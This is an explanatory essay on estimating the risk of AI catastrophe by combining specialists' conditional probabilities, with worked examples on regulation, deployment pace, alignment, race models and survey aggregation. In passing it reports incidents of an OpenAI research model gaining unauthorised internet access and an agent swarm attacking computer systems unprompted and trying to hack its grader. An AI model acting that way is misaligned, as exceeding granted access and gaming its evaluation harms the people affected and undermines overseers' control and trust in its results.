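# Linked subquestions and specialist answers on AI catastrophe

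## The question and the probabilities it is built from

The risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that the technology causes harm on the scale of a major war or a pandemic, or worse. Some writers mean human extinction, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, sets a lower threshold of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democratic institutions. Estimates vary far more than definitions do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, who puts it at effectively zero.

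Part of the difficulty is that this is a *composite question*: its answer depends on several subquestions, and these belong to different fields. Roughly, the division looks like this:

- Whether alignment succeeds (computer science, and within it the small field of alignment research). *Alignment* means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. It "succeeds", in the sense used here, if adequate methods exist by the time anyone needs them.
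- *Deployment pace*, or how fast people put increasingly capable AI systems to use (economics, since this turns on costs, competition and how firms reorganise work).
- How strongly governments regulate (political science and law).
- How capable the systems become, and when (machine learning and forecasting).
- What a misused or uncontrolled system could actually do to people (biology, cybersecurity and military studies, depending on the threat).

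Large assessments of AI already divide the work in a similar way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts for *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has separate chapters on capabilities, loss of control, labour markets and risk management. They sent early drafts to outside subject-matter experts before circulating a consolidated version.

It matters who answers each subquestion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes what AI can do, how widely people deploy it, and how far society changes as a result. It cites a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Other forecasts have since moved much earlier, so the dates are of limited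 use now, but the 69-year gap between them is more interesting. AI researchers supplied both dates, although the second depends on economic adoption as well as capability, and there is no particular reason to think that people who build AI systems are good at forecasting adoption.

### Why nobody can answer the whole question

In *AI Timelines*, an early essay on forecasting when AI will transform the world, Holden Karnofsky listed the subquestions behind such a forecast and the fields they draw on. Comparing AI models with brains takes knowledge of AI and neuroscience, and judging whether growth could become explosive takes knowledge of growth economics and economic history. Several subquestions need two fields at once, so even a single subquestion may need more than one kind of expert. Karnofsky concluded that no job or credential makes someone an expert on the whole forecast, and he thought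 it a mistake to leave it to AI researchers alone.

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) uses the term "hybridized questions" for questions that call for evidence or skills from two or more fields. His example is the cause of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. On his account, an expert has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. He also allows fields to be very narrow, so a person can be an expert on one subquestion and an outsider on a closely related one. Researchers who take on a hybridized question will therefore often lack expertise in at least one of its fields.

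This seems to happen inside AI as well, where "AI expert" covers at least two specialties, machine learning and AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to quantify risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Participants said that few experts have deep knowledge of a risk domain, that even fewer also understand AI development, and that meaningful estimates require people with both kinds of knowledge.

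The natural plan, then, is to put each subquestion to a *specialist* (someone with expert knowledge of that subquestion and no special knowledge of the others) and combine the answers. Engineers have worked this way for decades. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke the failure of a nuclear plant into smaller events, gave each a probability, and used these to calculate the probability of the accident. The obvious alternative is to have one large group judge everything, as Saeri and colleagues did with 24 kinds of AI risk. That avoids having to fit separate answers together, but it means asking most people about matters outside their own field.

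### Conditional and unconditional estimates

Dividing the work among specialists is difficult because one specialist's answer can depend on another's subject. Whether alignment will succeed, for example, depends partly on how fast companies deploy their systems, so an alignment researcher who gives a single probability has to guess at deployment pace, which is the economist's subject. The solution is to ask the researcher for an answer in the form "if X, then Y with probability p" and get the probability of X from someone else.

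Sarma and colleagues recommend questions of this form for another reason. A government that is told an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether its own choices would change that chance. Saeri and colleagues used a similar approach when they asked experts to rate every risk under two sets of assumptions. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are, but only five risks stayed above 10% if they adopt pragmatic mitigations. These estimates don't depend on how likely the mitigations are to be adopted.

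Some notation makes this exact. A probability here is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how confident a well-informed person should be. (Frequencies are no help, because the world will go through the arrival of advanced AI only once.) An *unconditional estimate* is the probability of an event A with nothing further assumed, written P(A). A *conditional estimate* is the probability of A on the assumption that another event S holds, written P(A|S) and read "the probability of A given S". The assumed event S is the *condition*. The standard definition is a ratio:

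P(A|S) = P(A and S) / P(S)

The ratio is the share of S's probability that falls on possibilities where A also holds. It is undefined if P(S) is zero.

The phrase "with nothing further assumed" needs a caveat, because every estimate depends on many beliefs the estimator never states. The statistician Bruno de Finetti held that all probabilities are conditional for this reason. Kenny Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, argues that for degrees of belief this confuses background beliefs with conditions, which have different roles. The distinction matters in practice when several specialists share the work, because their background beliefs don't appear in the formula and two of them may hold different ones without noticing. A condition does appear, so someone can be asked how likely it is.

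Two events are *dependent* when learning about one changes the probability of the other. Formally, A and S are independent if P(A and S) = P(A) × P(S), and dependent otherwise. If every subquestion about AI were independent of the rest, unconditional estimates would be enough, and specialists would not need to think about each other's fields.

Where there is dependence, the complete description is a *joint distribution*, which gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subquestions. All other probabilities follow from it by adding and dividing. A joint distribution is hard to state directly, but the ratio above provides a way to build one. Multiply both sides by P(S) and it becomes P(A and S) = P(S) × P(A|S). Bring in a third event R, apply the same step twice, and the result is the *chain rule*:

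P(R and S and A) = P(R) × P(S|R) × P(A|R and S)

The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it requires no assumptions about the world. It makes the plan look feasible because a different person could, in principle, supply each factor on the right-hand side.

### A worked example

Let R stand for strong regulation of AI, S for slow deployment, and A for alignment succeeding. Three specialists give the following answers. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

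- A policy specialist thinks strong regulation as likely as not: P(R) = 0.5.
- An economist thinks slow deployment fairly likely with strong regulation and unlikely without it: P(S|R) = 0.6 and P(S|not R) = 0.2.
- An alignment researcher thinks the odds are good if deployment is slow and even if it is fast: P(A|S) = 0.8 and P(A|not S) = 0.5.

The economist and the alignment researcher must each give two probabilities, one for the case where the condition holds and one for the case where it doesn't. An economist who said only "0.6 if there is strong regulation" would give no estimate for the case without strong regulation.

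We now have the first two factors of the chain rule. The third is P(A|R and S), the probability that alignment succeeds given both strong regulation and slow deployment, but the alignment researcher considered only deployment. Using the researcher's 0.8 for this factor means assuming that once deployment pace is known, regulation makes no further difference to alignment.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this relation *screening off*. S screens off R from A when P(A|R and S) = P(A|S). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives one typical case as a chain in which the first event causes the second, the second causes the third, and the first affects the third in no other way. Unprotected sex leads to AIDS only through HIV infection, so among people who already have the virus, how they caught it should make no difference to their chance of developing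 AIDS. In the example, regulation is the first event, slow deployment the second and successful alignment the third. The calculation also needs the equality to hold for fast deployment, so that P(A|R and not S) = P(A|not S) = 0.5.

With that assumption, the five numbers fix the whole joint distribution:

| Strong regulation (R) | Slow deployment (S) | Alignment succeeds (A) | Calculation | Probability |
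|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.24 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.06 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.10 |
| yes | no | no | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.10 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.08 |
| no | yes | no | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.02 |
| no | no | yes | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| no | no | no | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.20 |

Adding the four rows in which alignment succeeds gives 0.62. The law of total probability, which Easwaran describes, gives the same total in fewer steps, by multiplying each conditional estimate by the probability of its condition and adding the products.

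P(S) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

P(A) = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62

So slow deployment has a 40% chance, alignment has a 62% chance of succeeding, and the chance of failure is 38%. (Failure is still one step short of catastrophe. Getting from one to the other would take a further conditional estimate, probably from yet another specialist.)

None of the three specialists could have worked out the 62% alone. Dividing the work also makes the estimate easy to revise. If the policy specialist raises P(R) from 0.5 to 0.8 after reading the news, P(S) rises to 0.52 and P(A) to about 0.66, and the other two specialists don't have to give new estimates.

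The table also shows the dependence. Strong regulation and slow deployment occur together with probability 0.30, but if they were independent, that probability would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Regulation and alignment are dependent too, even though no specialist linked them directly. P(A|R) is 0.68, while P(A|not R) is 0.56. Someone who learned only that alignment had succeeded should therefore raise their probability of strong regulation from 0.50 to about 0.55.

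### Two assumptions behind the 62%

The first is that each specialist was able to give the conditional estimate. "If deployment is slow, alignment succeeds with probability 0.8" is mostly a statement about alignment, but to arrive at the 0.8 the researcher had to picture how slow deployment would be, how long it would stay slow, and what AI companies would do with the extra time. The economist likewise needed some idea of what strong regulation would forbid. A conditional question whose condition lies in another field may itself be what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question, and the specialist may lack the evidence to answer it.

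The second assumption is that S screens off R from A. No specialist said so, and it isn't obvious which of them could. It can fail, for instance if regulation affects alignment by some route other than deployment pace. Eight probabilities that must add up to 1 leave seven free to vary. The specialists supplied five, and this assumption fixes the other two. With ten yes-or-no subquestions, a full joint distribution would take 1,023 numbers, far more than anyone could sensibly ask of experts, so some simplification of this kind is unavoidable.

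Modellers often simplify by leaving links out. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models of AI risk treat their parameters as independent, an assumption they consider "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be linked, and someone has to decide which links to keep.

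A specialist says that if S is true, A has a probability of 0.8. Someone else has a probability for S from another field and wants to multiply the two, but cannot check the 0.8. The question is under what conditions that person can use the specialist's estimate.

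## How pace, policy and alignment depend on one another

Events in 2026 suggest that several of the links between the subquestions are strong, which makes it risky to use the alignment researcher's 0.8 without considering deployment and regulation. The links also run in more directions than in the worked example, where regulation affects pace and pace affects alignment, with no effects in the other direction.

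### Pace to alignment

Pace usually matters because safety researchers need time to study a system, find out what is wrong with it and develop a fix, and testers need time to check that the fix works. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gap between what AI systems can do and the capacity of developers and institutions to monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Neither has an agreed scale, as they acknowledge, but the comparison is still useful. Delaying a dangerous capability by a year helps only to the extent that control improves during that year.

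The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone much or act coherently as agents, which left researchers little to study. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that current models are far more informative, and that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

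In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance capabilities to work that includes alignment.

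In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a six-week delay to one training run delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works, and thinks it slightly understates the delay. The effect is so small largely because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

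The same group has estimated the effect of stronger measures. One is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model for AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026) also ran the group's model on this proposal in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). They explain that the delay would be short because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Another measure, which Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, is a cap on the share of a company's computing power ("compute") that goes to capabilities research.

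| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
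| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | The rapid acceleration expected once AI automates AI research | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

All of these are conditional estimates, and some of the conditions lie well outside the study of AI.

Technical assumptions alone can shift forecasts substantially. In the AI Futures Project's model, progress depends on how fast AI systems acquire "research taste", or good judgment about which experiments to run and how to interpret the results. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant that separates the part of this judgment that is easy to check from the part that isn't, and made the second part improve at a sixth of the speed. This moved the date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, and that 20-month delay is longer than any measure in the table would produce. Earlier forecasts based on computing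 power have moved even further. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and by 1999 had changed his prediction to 2040.

The model also assumes that AI progress does not affect the growth of computing power. ronbodkin's variant does the same, with growth of about 180% a year, and ronbodkin considers this reasonable over two years if there is no market crash. Whether there will be a crash is a question for an economist.

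A delay at one company postpones dangerous capabilities worldwide only if no other company develops them first. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland's figures for the longer waiting period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls a generous assumption. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, say which combination of measures would be best "ignoring political feasibility". That is a sensible way to compare policies, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to adopt them.

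In the worked example, slow deployment raises the chance that alignment succeeds from 0.5 to 0.8. An alignment researcher who gave those numbers probably took "slow" to mean something like Amodei's extra year or two. Someone who counted Anthropic's delay as slow deployment and moved to 0.8 would be treating two or three days as if they were a year.

### Policy to pace

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. The legal publication Lawfare reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that an executive order in June had set out a voluntary framework for government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Parekh (2026), in the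 newsletter *'All Together Now' in AI*, adds that the government then restricted the release of models from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

The order shows that a government can change the pace of deployment almost overnight, through a legal route that a policy specialist might not have counted as "strong regulation". It is weaker evidence about the pace of research. Customers lost access to existing models for about three weeks, but it is much less clear how much the order slowed work on the next ones.

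That difference shows that "deployment pace" can mean how fast companies sell AI or how fast they use it themselves to build the next model. The export-control order affected sales, while a waiting period would affect internal use but not customers. An economist who estimates P(S|R) will probably think about ordinary firms adopting AI. Internal use may matter more to an alignment researcher, since Amodei attributes the faster progress since the summer of 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors.

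Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect rules that slow American companies to slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil (use to train their own) and worse algorithms to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Lifland is less optimistic about what the United States can achieve alone. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead.

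Lifland and Parrack could both be right, even though they seem to disagree about geopolitics. Parrack's claim is about whether the United States would lose its advantage, while Lifland's conclusion depends on how long alignment will take. A policy specialist who sided with Lifland would be relying on an answer from alignment research.

Policy can also affect alignment without changing the pace. Amodei wants governments to require AI companies to admit "embedded evaluators", independent experts with roughly the access of an employee, who would help assess whether models and the processes that train them are aligned. If this worked, the probability of alignment would depend on regulation even when the deployment pace was known, so the worked example would need two numbers in place of 0.8 and two in place of 0.5, one for each level of regulation.

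### Safety incidents to pace and policy

Alignment affects pace in turn. From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a failure of control let a research model gain limited access to the internet. The pause led to a lasting change in how the company trains. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that training of frontier models now runs with no live internet access.

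An earlier incident influenced policy proposals for the whole industry. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei gave the incident as one of two reasons for proposing a slowdown in September. He feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage. By the evening of the proposal, Parekh writes, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him. They could agree publicly without slowing down, however, and companies sometimes slow down for other reasons. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay in November.

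OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed making this link a formal rule, with common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would commit to staying within the limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would be good, but not as good as other proposals, partly because developers could game the measure.

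Under a rule like that, pace would depend on alignment, which already depends on pace. Policy and pace also depend on each other. Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that AI is moving too fast for most institutions, including governments, to keep up, so the pace of AI limits the policy that is supposed to control it. Because of these loops, two specialists can give answers that each look reasonable alone but can't both be right.

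### Competition to safety effort

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had put the same worry into mathematical form in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). Their model works like this:

- Some number of teams, n, race to build the first powerful AI.
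- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Teams value winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. They value a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 1, a team minds losing as much as it minds a disaster.

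The question is what safety levels the teams will choose in equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Doing so is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Undercutting therefore pays whenever s is greater than Δ/e, and the leader can't afford to be any safer than that:

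s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ/e is more than 1)

With a lead of 0.1 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.2, which still leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that additional teams and greater enmity can both increase the danger. They also found, to their surprise, that information can. Take two teams with full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1. If capabilities are public, the average lead is a third, so the chance of disaster is about 67%. If the teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(ne), which here is one half, and the chance of disaster is only 50%. Ignorance helps because a team that is behind can't tell how much safety it would have to give up in order to win. (With five teams and no information, the chance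 of disaster is 80%.)

Anthropic's delay fits the model reasonably well. A leader can use some of its lead for safety, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leads are so short. The result about information is more awkward for Larsen and Dean's proposal that AI companies publish verified figures for how they use their compute, because those figures would show each company how close its rivals are. But Larsen and Dean want disclosure to support a cap on capabilities research, and the race model has no regulator who could impose one.

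The assumption that safety always slows a team down is also disputable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract talented staff and other companies copy those practices to compete. If he is right, some kinds of safety would increase c in the model. His evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting, and he admits that a company that leads the race also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy because it encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy Anthropic's safety practices, which he considers "woefully inadequate".

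### What each field holds fixed

A team in the race model can eliminate the risk by choosing s = 1, so it can achieve alignment by giving up a known amount of speed. Many alignment researchers would say that nobody knows how much speed a team would have to give up, or whether any method of achieving alignment exists yet. Armstrong and his co-authors were studying competition, so they had to assume something about alignment, much as the AI Futures Project had to assume something about compute and politics.

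In *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should go on using an AI technology that makes it richer but might destroy it. In his main example, AI makes consumption grow by g = 10% a year and carries a δ = 1% chance of human extinction each year. The probability that people are still alive after T years is e^(−δT), and if they are, they consume e^(gT) times as much as at the start.

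Another year of AI adds a fraction g to consumption and puts everything at risk with probability δ. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Then it is best to continue as long as g is greater than δ × v, and to stop when

v = g/δ

With Jones's numbers, g/δ is 10. He starts v at about 6, and it rises as people get richer because they have more to lose by dying. If utility is logarithmic (each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing), v rises by 0.1 a year and reaches 10 after 40 years. By then people are about 55 times richer, and the cumulative chance of extinction is about 33%. If the benefit of extra consumption falls off faster, as many economists think, the best stopping point can come after only four or five years, with a cumulative risk of about 4%.

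Jones shows how much the answer depends on people's attitudes to consumption, which is a matter for economics. The answer is just as sensitive to the annual risk, δ, which has to be estimated outside economics. With logarithmic utility, raising δ from 1% to 2% reduces g/δ to 5, which is below the initial value of 6, so society should never use the technology. If δ is instead 0.5%, society should use it for 140 years. An alignment researcher could reasonably be unsure whether the annual risk is 0.5% or 2%.

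The basic model also keeps δ constant, whatever society does. But if faster growth leaves less time for alignment, a higher g should mean a higher δ. Jones partly relaxed the assumption of a constant δ in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), where spending on safety can lower the risk. He concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile under most of his assumptions. His model still takes the size of the initial risk and the effectiveness of the spending as inputs.

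Whether this matters depends on the question. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model of an AI company that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers, where safety research lowers the risk. Gan asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. The probability of catastrophe at full speed is again an input, and Gan tries both 75% and 25%. Taking compute from customers early reduces the probability from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in the other. In both cases, it becomes worth taking compute from capabilities research as well at the same point.

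An economist can use Gan's result about where the compute should come from without settling how dangerous AI is. The 51% and the 14%, however, are each only as reliable as the figure used to calculate them. Jones's stopping rule is also sensitive to its inputs, because a modest change in δ reverses the advice.

### Institutions, or the interaction itself

People who accept these links can still disagree about which matters most. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most weight to institutions. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption is slow because people, organisations and laws have to change first. Their main precedent is electric power. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors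 until owners had redesigned buildings and reorganised work to suit the motors, which took decades.

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They now call AI transformative and expect rapid progress to continue, but they still think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient. If they are right, slow deployment is likely even without strong regulation, and the economist's P(S|not R) of 0.2 is much too low.

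The strongest evidence against them comes from inside the AI companies. A company that builds AI can use it for its own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to reorganise, and Amodei says that this is already speeding up progress. Kapoor and his co-authors take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. ronbodkin's model gives some idea of how much this gap could matter, since slower progress in hard-to-check research judgment was enough to delay a major milestone in the model by 20 months.

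*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to influence them by ordinary means such as withdrawing their labour.

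The effects then reinforce one another, even if no single AI system seeks power or disobeys its user. Companies that have grown rich from automation can press for laws that favour more of it. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies instead of from wages has less reason to listen to its citizens, and a culture increasingly produced by AI may make all this seem normal. People usually correct a failure in the economy, the state or culture through one of the other two, for example by voting for a government that will restrain companies. That becomes difficult when all three are moving in the same direction.

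The crux is whether institutions will keep slowing AI down or whether AI will change the institutions too. Historical cases support Narayanan and Kapoor, but in those cases people still had to run the new technology. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible way for AI to change institutions, but they don't estimate how likely it is, and it requires AI to replace people on a large scale. Narayanan and Kapoor study how soon that happens. If adoption takes decades, people will have more time to notice the change in institutions and resist it.

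Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, existential catastrophe would be an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions such as AI-generated misinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability wear down society's resilience over a long period, until a shock triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. The scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require a final shock, since people could lose their influence while remaining materially well off. Either way, specialists in these smaller harms have part of the answer to the composite question, although people often treat their subject as separate from existential risk.

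It also means that catastrophe could still happen if alignment succeeded. If there were then a 10% chance of catastrophe by one of these gradual routes, it would add 0.62 × 0.1 = 0.062, or about six percentage points, to the total risk in the worked example. Nobody asked any of the three specialists about this chance.

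## What happens when linked premises are multiplied

In the worked example, the probability of strong regulation, slow deployment and alignment succeeding all together is 0.24, from the first row of the joint distribution. Asking each specialist for a single unconditional estimate and multiplying the results would avoid having to track so many links, but it would give about 0.12, the product of 0.5 for strong regulation, 0.4 for slow deployment and 0.62 for alignment succeeding.

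Unconditional estimates do put limits on the answer. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the limits on the probability that all of them happen are the *Fréchet bounds*, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The upper limit holds because a combination of events can't be more likely than the least likely event in it. The lower limit comes from adding up the chances of failure. Five premises with a probability of 0.8 each have a 0.2 chance of failing, and those chances add up to 1. If no two failures ever coincide, exactly one premise fails in every possible future, so the probability that all five hold is zero. If the failures always coincide, that probability is 0.8.

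| Premises | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Five at 0.8 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| Worked example (0.5, 0.4, 0.62) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.4 |

The ranges are wide, and the product that most current models of AI risk rely on is only one point in each.

Unconditional estimates are even less help with conditional questions. If we know only that P(S) = 0.4 and P(A) = 0.62, then P(A and S) can be anything from 0.02 to 0.4. Dividing by P(S) gives a range of 0.05 to 1 for P(A|S), so nobody could have worked out the alignment researcher's 0.8 from the unconditional estimates.

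### When the same uncertainty affects several premises

Premises can be dependent even if none of them causes another. Suppose a catastrophe requires two stages, and nobody knows whether people will handle dangerous AI well or badly. Each stage has a probability of 0.2 if they handle it well and 0.8 if they handle it badly. The two cases are equally likely, so the right estimate for either stage alone is 0.5.

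Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives 0.25. That would be correct if people's competence at one stage had nothing to do with their competence at the other. But if they handle both stages equally well or equally badly, the product is 0.04 in one case and 0.64 in the other, and the average is 0.34. The difference is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together:

average of xy = (average of x × average of y) + covariance of x and y

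0.34 = 0.25 + 0.09

The chain rule gives the same answer, provided that the second factor is conditional on the first stage happening. The first stage would be evidence that people are handling AI badly, so it raises the probability of the second stage from 0.5 to 0.68, and 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. Using 0.5 for both stages ignores that evidence.

The error grows quickly with the number of stages. With six stages, multiplying together a 0.5 for each stage gives 1.6%, while the correct answer is 13%.

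*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) argued that the best estimate of the risk from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) was only about 1.6%. Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums that often discuss AI risk, asking how likely they thought each of several steps between the invention of AGI and catastrophe was. A spreadsheet then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the picks, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to estimate the chance that humanity is alone in the universe.

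About half of the products were below 3%, although around 5% of them were at least 50%. The low results are so common because one very low pick drags the whole product down and no high pick can make up for it. (Multiplying by 100% only leaves the product where it was.)

That much is correct, but the 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme values more influence than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 products was 9.65%. Readers of the essay objected that only the ordinary average works as a probability, and they seem to be right. For example, suppose a bet pays if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other has either a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads, with both possibilities equally likely. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so overall it is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and someone who relied on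 that figure would turn down many good bets.

The random picking causes a different problem, because it mixes answers from different respondents. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%. Their own products are close to 0 and 94%, which average 47%. If we pick each step's answer from either person at random, the average product is 2.6%, because nearly every combination mixes the pessimist's high numbers with the optimist's low ones. Bates checked how much this mattered by multiplying each respondent's own answers first and then averaging the products, which gave 17.3% instead of about 9.6%.

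The choice of average reduced the estimate about sixfold, and mixing up the respondents reduced it by nearly half. Without either, the estimate is 17.3%, close to the 18.7% that Bates got by multiplying typical answers and then set out to correct. The 17.3% isn't obviously right either, because it assumes each respondent is right about everything or nothing. A person can be right about incentives and wrong about alignment, in which case the best summary of the survey is probably between 9.6% and 17.3%.

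Bates also recommended finding out whether the risk is high or low, since the two cases call for different policies. The criticism does not undermine this advice. The survey suggested that the most informative question to study was whether people could contain an AI system trying to take power.

### Separating ignorance from chance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, thinks single probabilities are the wrong tool for a subject like this, because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance and very little from randomness. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Three different numbers describe the chance of rolling a star:

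- *Belief*, the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6, because one side definitely has a star.
- *Plausibility*, or what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, is 4/6, because only two sides are definitely blank.
- Probability is 1/3, if the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen.

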